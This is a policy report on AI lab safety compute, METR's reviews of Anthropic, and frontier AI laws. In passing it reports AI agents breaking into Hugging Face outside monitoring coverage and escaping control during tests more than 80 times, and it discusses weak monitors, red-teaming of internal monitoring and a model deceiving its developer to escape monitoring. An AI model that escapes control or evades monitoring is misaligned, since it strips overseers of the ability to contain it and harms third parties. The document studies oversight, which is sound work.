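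Monitoring the lab's own AI agents is a harder case, because it happens inside the research operation. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference it covers. At that rate, monitoring all of Anthropic's AI-driven research would take up to 2.4 percent of research compute (20 percent of 12 percent). The real figure would be lower, because some of that 12 percent goes to experiments that agents start, which aren't inference. But if Anthropic counts monitoring as safety work, monitoring could use a substantial part of the 6 percent, leaving less for research into making future models safe.

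### Whether safety research needs less compute

Staff numbers illustrate Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. Suppose each capability researcher uses several times as much compute as each safety researcher:

| Compute per capability researcher, compared with a safety researcher | Share of researchers in safety if safety uses 6% of research compute |
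|---|---|
| The same | 6% |
| 3 times as much | 16% |
| 5 times as much | 24% |
| 10 times as much | 39% |

So a lab could report 6 percent whether more than a third of its researchers work on safety or one in seventeen do. The compute figure would be much more useful alongside a headcount for the same week.

However, the caution doesn't show that Anthropic's safety researchers have as much compute as they could use. Anthropic is short of chips, so they may design small experiments because they don't expect approval for large ones. Their low use of compute would then be partly a result of the shortage. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing how often it turned down or delayed safety researchers' compute requests. The same figure would have exposed the problems of OpenAI's Superalignment team.

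If Anthropic is right, the implication is awkward for the company, because the case for delaying stronger models gets stronger as safety research needs less compute. If nine tenths of the safety learning in Gan's model needed no dedicated compute, instead of half, extra chips would add little, but delaying stronger models would give all of the learning more time. A lab that wanted more safety compute should then take it from capability research, however useful the freed chips might later be to customers.

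### The 6 percent as a share of all compute

To convert the 6 percent into a share of Anthropic's total compute, we need to know how much of that total goes to research. Anthropic doesn't publish that figure, but Gan puts the share of compute spending that went to serving paying customers in the first half of 2026 at no more than 27 percent. That leaves at least 73 percent for research and everything else.

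Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $1.39 billion a year earlier. If 73 percent of that went to research, research compute cost about $4.06 billion. The 6 percent for safety would then be about $0.24 billion, or 4.4 percent of the total expense. The table repeats the calculation for other research shares.

| Research share of all compute | Safety share of all compute | Safety compute in the second quarter of 2026 |
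|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0% | $0.17 billion |
| 60% | 3.6% | $0.20 billion |
| 73% | 4.4% | $0.24 billion |
| 85% | 5.1% | $0.28 billion |

The true research share could be above or below 73 percent. It is lower if free users and staff who use Claude for ordinary office work take a lot of compute, because Gan's calculation includes their use in the 73 percent. It could be higher if paying customers used much less than the 27 percent limit. Even if research used all the compute, safety research would be no more than 6 percent of the total.

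The conversion also treats a share of chip use as an equal share of spending. If safety researchers mostly get older chips that cost half as much per hour as everyone else's, 6 percent of the chip-hours is about 3 percent of the cost. The infrastructure expense may include storage and networking, which different kinds of work use in different proportions.

The dates don't match either, since the measured week falls in the third quarter. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure that quarter at nearly $10 billion. If spending grew steadily between the middle of the second quarter and the middle of the third, Anthropic was spending about $640 million a week in mid-July. By the 4.4 percent estimate, about $28 million of that went to safety.

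Even a small share of this compute is a large sum. If the same percentages held for the whole third quarter, safety compute cost about $440 million, about as much as Anthropic's entire compute bill for 2023 ($433 million). A safety team that gets a small, constant share of a fast-growing total can run experiments that it couldn't have run three years ago, but the capability research it has to keep up with has grown just as fast.

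Anthropic can probably change safety's share of its research compute more quickly than it can change its total compute. Gan notes that Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments, made well before the chips go into use. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, puts those commitments at roughly $800 billion. One percent of that is about $8 billion, so how Anthropic defines and sets its safety share will matter a lot over the life of the contracts.

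### The call for a third

In 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. Anthropic's 6 percent is numerically less than a fifth of that share, but the two are not directly comparable because the proposal covers whole budgets, including salaries, while Anthropic's figure covers only compute. "Ethical use" could also include work on privacy or discrimination that Anthropic may not have counted as safety.

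Spending on staff could narrow the gap considerably. Suppose compute is 70 percent of a lab's research budget and staff are 30 percent. If safety gets 6 percent of the compute and half of the staff spending, it gets about 19 percent of the total budget (4.2 plus 15). To reach a third of the budget, it would need 97 percent of the staff spending. If compute and staff each make up half of the budget, safety would need 61 percent of the staff spending to reach a third.

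Anthropic therefore probably spends well under a third of its research budget on safety, unless staff make up an unusually large part of that budget or safety is defined very broadly. Assuming research took 73 percent of total compute in the second quarter, a third of research compute would have cost about $1.35 billion, more than five times the estimate for safety compute.

Anthropic's 6 percent is lower than the starting safety share in Gan's model, which is 5 percent of all compute, or 9 percent of the compute used for research of either kind. The model's constant share of 14.8 percent of all compute is 23 percent of research compute.

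### What legal liability adds

Anthropic published the 6 percent estimate on its website and filed its registration statement more than five weeks later, on 26 October. Claims in the filing are stronger evidence than claims on the website, because investors who sue over a material error or misleading omission in the filing generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

They can also sue the directors and the banks that manage the sale, who can defend themselves by showing that they investigated the claims properly. This gives people other than the company's managers a strong reason to check the document before the sale. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) covers a large sale, in which the company and some existing shareholders offer 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or $58 billion to $64 billion in all.

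This liability applies to the registration statement as it stands when it takes effect. It had not taken effect when Anthropic filed that amendment on 17 November, so the company could still correct it. US companies have to include audited annual accounts in such a statement, but half-year accounts are usually unaudited. Gan's limit of 38 percent for paying customers in 2025 is therefore probably more reliable than the 27 percent limit for early 2026, although the newer figure is more relevant to the July estimate.

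Anthropic's later registration statement doesn't extend this protection to the website figure. Fraud law can apply to a company's other public statements, but an investor who sued over one would usually have to show that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. That is hard to show for a number that Anthropic presented as an estimate.

Putting the 6 percent estimate in the filing would help only a little. Securities law protects people who lose money on shares, and few investors would care whether safety had used 6 or 4 percent of research compute. In the second quarter, the difference would have been about $80 million, compared with the $5.56 billion Anthropic spent on compute. A court might well decide that an error of that size wasn't material. The public has a different interest in the figure, because a lab that overstates its safety work may persuade people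 that it needs less supervision.

A company also has reason to overstate its safety spending to the public and governments, but it may prefer to understate that spending to investors. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic does this with investors in the filing, "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". On his reading, Anthropic also tells investors that its business will lose to rivals unless AI can take over improving AI, which would explain why research gets so much of the compute.

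Anthropic's figure for its safety share would be more credible if the company gave the same one to both audiences. A check by someone who could look at the compute jobs and their labels would be better still. Anthropic says the outside evaluators it plans to embed will monitor these measurements.

### What outsiders can work out about OpenAI and other labs

OpenAI's published and leaked figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's. OpenAI's 2023 pledge, its estimate for monitoring, and the 1 to 2 percent that the Superalignment team reportedly received are not shares of research compute for a stated week, month or year.

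Outside estimates can supply the missing total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes a database of the computing capacity that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI use. Epoch AI explains that some developers rent most of their capacity from other companies, so an outsider who counted only the chips a lab owned could miss most of its compute.

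Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's capacity at that time was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips. If research used half of that, in line with the estimate for OpenAI's 2025 spending, it had the equivalent of about 850,000 H100s. To match Anthropic's 6 percent, OpenAI would have needed to use about 51,000 of those for safety.

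On one reading of its 2023 pledge, OpenAI had to keep about 20,000 H100s running for superintelligence alignment, a fifth of what it had at the end of that year. Those chips would have been about 2.4 percent of its research compute two years later. So OpenAI could have kept the pledge and still had a smaller safety share than Anthropic reported, unless its other safety work made up the difference. The comparison is rough, because the two shares are for dates more than six months apart and the pledge covered a narrower kind of work than Anthropic's estimate.

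This calculation doesn't show how much compute OpenAI gave to safety. Epoch AI's estimates cover research, training and inference, and outsiders can't easily tell a safety experiment from any other use of a chip. They can use the total to estimate safety compute only if the lab also states a share. If OpenAI announced that safety had used 10 percent of its research compute at the end of 2025, outsiders could work out that it was claiming about 85,000 H100s and ask which projects had used them.

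The same is true of Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. An estimate that a lab has a million chips for research doesn't show whether 5,000 or 100,000 of them are running safety experiments. To find out, an outsider would need the lab's job records or a disclosure based on them, preferably one that an independent auditor had verified, as Dean and Larsen propose.

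## METR's reviews inside Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that had access to o3 for 15 days in 2025, has been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October of that year. In October 2026, METR judged from a confidential Anthropic document that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Claude models had been low in July. In November, after eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR did not verify in either review how much compute, staff or testing time goes to safety.

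### What METR could see

In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) cover one section of the August 2026 report. They call their work "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on the internal version of the report, so they did not interview staff or inspect Anthropic's systems.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research and development (R&D), was a much bigger job. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it, for a total of roughly 28 person-weeks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) lists performance data for unreleased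 models and surveys of employees among the material they reviewed.

Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. Even so, METR got more access than it expected.

| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Was the risk from misaligned models low? | How much faster is Anthropic improving its models? |
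| Evidence | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Private Risk Report, benchmark scores, training compute, staffing data, AI usage, staff surveys |
| Interviews | None | About 15 |
| Time | Not given; published 20 October | 12 August to 29 October |
| Payment | Not mentioned in the note on scope and access | None, but free use of Anthropic's models |
| Anthropic's rights | Veto publication or redact any part | Redact non-public information |
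| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

### Low risk, but not because of the safety work

Anthropic gives several reasons in its Risk Report for thinking that its models won't cause a catastrophe. They are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide. Severe misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. And if a model did misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage. (The report also contains a review of this argument by Claude, which nobody should mistake for an independent one.)

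METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Jurkovic and colleagues gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate" as a basis for confidently ruling out misalignment, and weren't confident that a higher risk would have shown up.

As models improve, their limited ability will no longer be a reason to consider them safe, and the safety argument will have to rest on the safeguards alone. METR didn't think the safeguards were good enough for that yet, which is uncomfortable for a lab that wants to show that its safety work is keeping up.

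The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. A careful outsider with only the public report would therefore have overestimated the monitoring.

A review can also change what the lab publishes. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, then updated its review and said it expected the public report to change in similar ways. Both versions of the review are public, with an appendix on the differences.

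### About twice as fast

In the November assessment, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, scores since October 2025 rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

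When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. It suggested two reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other labs do. An unusually slow period before late 2025 could also make the later rise look bigger than it was.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at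 their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Researchers who set up experiments faster may still have to wait for chips to run them.

If METR is right, AI capabilities now advance about as much during a six-week test as they used to during a twelve-week one, so testers have about half as much time for the same amount of progress. AI may also speed up safety research, but METR's estimate covers only capabilities, so it doesn't show whether safety work is keeping up.

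METR also compared Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This wasn't false, but few readers would have guessed that the central estimate in the private report was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

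METR reached a similar finding in a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What Anthropic removed

The rules on redaction changed between the two reviews. METR agreed to the October review under older terms, which let Anthropic veto publication or cut any part. Anthropic cut nothing. METR made minor changes after the company commented, but did not change any of its conclusions.

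For the November assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could disclose any removals and say whether a finding depended significantly on the removed information. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that, under the terms announced in October, Anthropic can't veto the conclusions METR publishes.

Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, when it had the power to stop publication, and a great deal from the November one, when it had less power. The difference probably has more to do with what each review covered than with the rules. The October review discusses the strength of an argument, while the November one drew on details of how Anthropic trains its models, which a competitor could use. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts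 among the things METR saw but couldn't describe.

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The reason is a good one, since someone who worries about the speed of AI development shouldn't want to publish information that would increase it. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers can't tell which purpose a particular redaction served.

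METR still kept control of its methods and conclusions, so "about twice as fast" is what most of its team believed after seeing the evidence. METR also described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, at least in general terms, so readers know where the gaps are. Findings that embarrassed Anthropic, including the one about the factor of 2, stayed in the review, which is decent evidence that the company didn't use its rights to bury criticism.

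Every estimate in the benchmark range is above 1, so a reader who disregards METR's private evidence still has reason to think that Anthropic sped up, but not that its pace doubled.

The 80 percent figure is much less certain. METR calls it substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another evaluator could have reached a different number from the same material, and the public would have no way to judge which was right.

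### Safety compute, staff and testing time

METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to the news site Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment. That summary deserves less weight than METR's own words. If the summary is right, Anthropic's estimate that safety uses 6 percent of its research compute still has no outside confirmation, even though METR was working inside Anthropic and looking at compute data when the company published it.

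There may be an innocent reason, such as a lack of time. Confidentiality is not a convincing one, because the evaluators could still make a finding and have any trade secrets redacted. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute among the kinds of information the company can't share publicly, and says that it gives evaluators deep access for this reason.

METR didn't count the safety staff either. It had staffing data but used it to study the pace of research, and 15 interviews are too few to estimate how many people do safety work or how often launches interrupt them.

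The two reviews also did not measure how much time was allowed for testing before launches. The November assessment came close to measuring one useful part of this, because METR dated unreleased models by the day most employees could use them. Testing for risks inside the lab needs to be finished by that day.

METR has published how long it had to test one model, Claude Mythos 5.1. It had access for 10 business days, with the model's reasoning visible, and ran a small number of evaluations (METR, 2026). Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, which provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR's account fills a gap in Anthropic's summary of the work, which gave no dates. But it covers only one outside tester and doesn't show how long Anthropic's own staff had for testing.

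### How much assurance this provides

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) has a scale for judging reviews like METR's. It defines auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information, along with an evaluation of the developer's practices against relevant standards. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

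| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice, and a recommended starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a fuller view of risks across the company | Recommended near-term goal for the leading developers |
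| AAL-3 | Auditors take still less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can also rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues wrote before both METR reviews, so the levels assigned here are this report's judgement. The October review fits AAL-1. It covered risks from internal use as well as from released products, which is more than AAL-1 requires, but its only evidence was a single document that Anthropic had written. In the November assessment, METR had much of the access that AAL-2 calls for, but used it to examine a narrow question. METR still depended on records that Anthropic supplied, and the company could refuse requests. The November assessment therefore belongs between the two levels, closer to AAL-2 on access and to AAL-1 on scope.

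Neither review is anywhere near AAL-4. After its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, METR said that its practices wouldn't be robust to a developer trying to game the review. (Several METR employees are among the paper's many authors, so METR helped to write the scale by which others may judge it.)

Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders need to examine more than the finished model, because risk comes from a company's models together with its hardware and how it makes decisions, and a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test that the company's monitors didn't cover, and testing ChatGPT would not have revealed that gap in monitoring.

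Testing a model also can't show how much of its compute a lab used for safety. Suppose two labs each release a model that refuses 99 percent of a set of dangerous requests, but one used 3 percent of its research compute for safety and the other used 15 percent. The test can't distinguish them because labs can reach the same refusal rate with different amounts of compute. The second lab may have used the extra compute on problems that will only appear in later models, or it may have wasted it. An auditor would need job records, budgets and conversations with staff to find out which.

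Testing can still disprove some claims. If a lab says its filter blocks a certain request and the filter lets it through, the claim is false, regardless of the resources the lab put into it. Outsiders can also test internal safeguards if the lab allows it. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. This probably taught METR things about the monitoring that no risk report would have contained.

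Any review also goes out of date quickly. METR published its view of Anthropic's 15 July models 113 days later, on 5 November, and by then had evaluated two newer Claude models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and to withdraw those findings when the conditions change.

They also suggest a partial solution to redactions, in which an auditor publishes a shortened report and gives the full version to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator. The public would still have to rely on others who have seen the full report, but not only on the company and its reviewer.

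### METR's independence

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, and it used the free access to models mostly for data analysis. It can afford this because it had raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Because it doesn't depend on fees from labs, METR lacks one obvious reason to keep them happy.

METR has other conflicts of interest. One member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and labs. Such a rule would have made the offer much less of a problem.

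METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that the standards for financial auditors would rule out many such relationships. He also argues that METR has too few people for the job, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

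The objection about authority is the strongest. When Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't send its supervisor home. METR depends on Anthropic's consent for each document, and it says itself that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. The social ties worry me less than they worry Gyges, given how critical the October review was, 

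but friendly criticism is easier to sustain than a demand for records that the company would rather keep.

### Evaluators from several organisations

In September, Anthropic planned to embed evaluators from several organisations, who would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor its published measurements. By 15 October, the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people got company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

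Anthropic had filled only some of the other places. It said it was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. It wants evaluators who know how tests of frontier models can go wrong and hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

More evaluators would ease some of METR's problems. Anthropic would find it harder to punish one critic by withdrawing access if others would notice. Evaluators could also divide the work, with one team checking compute records while another tests safeguards. But if each organisation examines a different subject, the public will still have only one outside opinion on each. Having two teams separately study the same confidential evidence would help more. If a second evaluator had also arrived at "about twice as fast", readers could trust the figure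 more without Anthropic revealing anything further.

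## What laws and official codes require labs to show

METR sees only what Anthropic agrees to show it, but governments can compel a lab to hand over records. The European Union, California and New York have all adopted rules for the most capable AI models. None of these rules sets a minimum for safety spending, safety staff or testing time. The EU comes closest, because labs that sign its code of practice promise to give safety work appropriate resources and to tell a regulator what resources their testers had. California and New York mostly require labs to publish their own safety policies and follow them, so what outsiders can hold a lab to depends largely on what its policy promises.

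### The EU code of practice

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce any large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The Act is binding but leaves most of the detail to a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign the code. Those that don't can show in another way that they comply with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

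The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires each signatory's management to oversee how the company allocates people, money and compute to the staff responsible for managing the risks. The amounts have to be appropriate to those risks. The teams that evaluate models must get enough time to design, run and analyse their tests, and enough compute to repeat them.

None of this sets a legal minimum. A lab could give safety 3 percent or 15 percent of its research compute and call either share appropriate. But signatories also accept that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. So if most labs gave their testers four weeks, a lab that gave them one week would need a good explanation.

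The explanation would go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A signatory sends the Office a report on each new model, and the public gets at most a summary. The report includes the risk assessment, the test results and a description of the access and resources that internal and external testers had. It is due by the time the model goes on the EU market, but a lab acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to finish.

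For the code's first year, the Commission couldn't enforce the rules behind it. Since 2 August 2026, it has had the power to request information, get access to models and recall them. It can now fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving misleading information in reply to a formal request or for breaching the Act itself. For a lab with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million.

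However, the Commission can't fine a lab simply for breaking a promise in a voluntary code. It would have to show that the lab's testing fell short of the Act's requirements, which is harder when the standard is "adequate" testing time than when it is a set number of days.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it.

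The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that the framework must cover. They include safeguards, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside testers, and how the company reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively itself. The list does not include budgets, headcounts or testing time.

A lab can still bind itself on these points. If it commits in its framework to testing every model for at least four weeks, California can penalise it for stopping after one. A promise of "thorough testing" leaves it almost complete discretion. The law therefore gives a lab's lawyers a reason to keep numbers out of the framework, even though outsiders need them.

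A lab can also change its framework whenever it wants, but California now requires large developers to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic already logs its reasons for revising its policy.

The timing of reports has improved more clearly. A developer must publish a report on each new frontier model before or at release, and a system card counts if it contains the required information. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A large developer that reported on a new frontier model as late as OpenAI did on GPT-4o, or xAI on Grok 4, would now be breaking the law. But the report has to give only the release date, not the date testing began, so readers can't calculate the testing window from it.

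The public learns even less about models a lab uses internally. Large developers send summaries of their risk assessments for these models to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

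SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The rule for share-offering documents is stricter, since good faith doesn't protect the company itself.

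A lab that invented a figure for its safety compute might break this rule if the figure misled people about how the lab manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic's 6 percent would be a poor test case, because the company called it an estimate and safety work covers much more than catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

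The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. Legislators cut it from $10 million, according to the Assembly analysis. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue averaged $1 million every 20 minutes.

### Protection for whistleblowers

SB 53's whistleblower rules may do more to expose a rushed test than the reports it requires developers to publish. A developer may not retaliate against a safety employee who reports a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also can't use a contract to prevent such disclosures, so terms like those in the exit agreements that once silenced OpenAI's former staff couldn't lawfully stop a current safety employee from going to the attorney general.

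The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team may fall outside it. Legislators also dropped contractors from the bill, which leaves out many of the outside experts that labs hire to attack their models. Employees must report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, so these provisions don't protect a safety researcher who goes to a newspaper.

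Managers at OpenAI kept refusing the Superalignment team's requests for compute. A researcher in that position probably couldn't rely on SB 53, because a shortage of compute isn't in itself a violation or a specific danger. If the company's framework had promised the compute, the refusals would be evidence of a violation, and the researcher would have a much stronger case.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. The EU's general whistleblower protection law has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office accepts anonymous reports directly.

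### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments brought it much closer to California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). According to the law firm Davis Polk, the main duties of large developers are to publish a safety framework, follow it, file disclosures with the state and report safety incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

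New York therefore shares California's main weakness, which is that a lab can cut testing without breaking a promise if it never promised a particular amount. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes the most promising difference, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. If its authority extends that far, the office could require labs to disclose when testing began and ended, without a new law. Financial regulators are used to asking companies for figures in a standard form, and doing the same here would make labs' answers easier to compare.

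### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Each company agreed to set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

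The controls are supposed to monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and to give oversight staff enough authority to prevent models from hacking other systems (fullest account in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Press reports of the terms mention no minimum for safety compute, staff or testing time. An auditor might still examine testing time, but only if the company had made it a control.

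Even then, the findings would go to the company's own board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety. Unless that board could demand documents, it would depend on the companies' cooperation, much as METR does.

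The accord adds to earlier voluntary promises. Directors who receive a critical audit can't easily claim later that they didn't know about a problem, and a lawyer suing the company could ask for the report. The text also leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start". But as Rugaber and colleagues point out, companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to, and critics objected to the vague wording.

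### Complaints and lawsuits so far

The first public test of SB 53 came in September 2026, when the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the law's requirements. In it, the company promised to assess every new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to assign each a tier from one to three. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not include these tiers. OpenAI assessed those models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

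OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53, that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations. The reply didn't explain why the tiers were missing. If a court counted each release as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million, which is very little for OpenAI. But the complaint shows how the law can work, because anyone can compare a published promise with a published system card. The comparison is easier when the promise is specific.

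California's own lawsuit is much larger. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and developing dangerous models without adequate monitoring. The case centres on the break-in at Hugging Face. Bonta blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

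The complaint's first page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53 and apply to every kind of business. These laws can cover misleading safety claims unrelated to a lab's published framework.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical reports and stronger safeguards since the break-in (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said OpenAI had dealt constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

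Bonta describes that cooperation very differently. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of AI agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These are one side's allegations, but if they are accurate, even a state with subpoena power had trouble getting records that outside researchers can only ask for.

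SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report most of those incidents. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, but losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. An incident can also count if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that escapes a test environment and harms nobody may meet neither condition.

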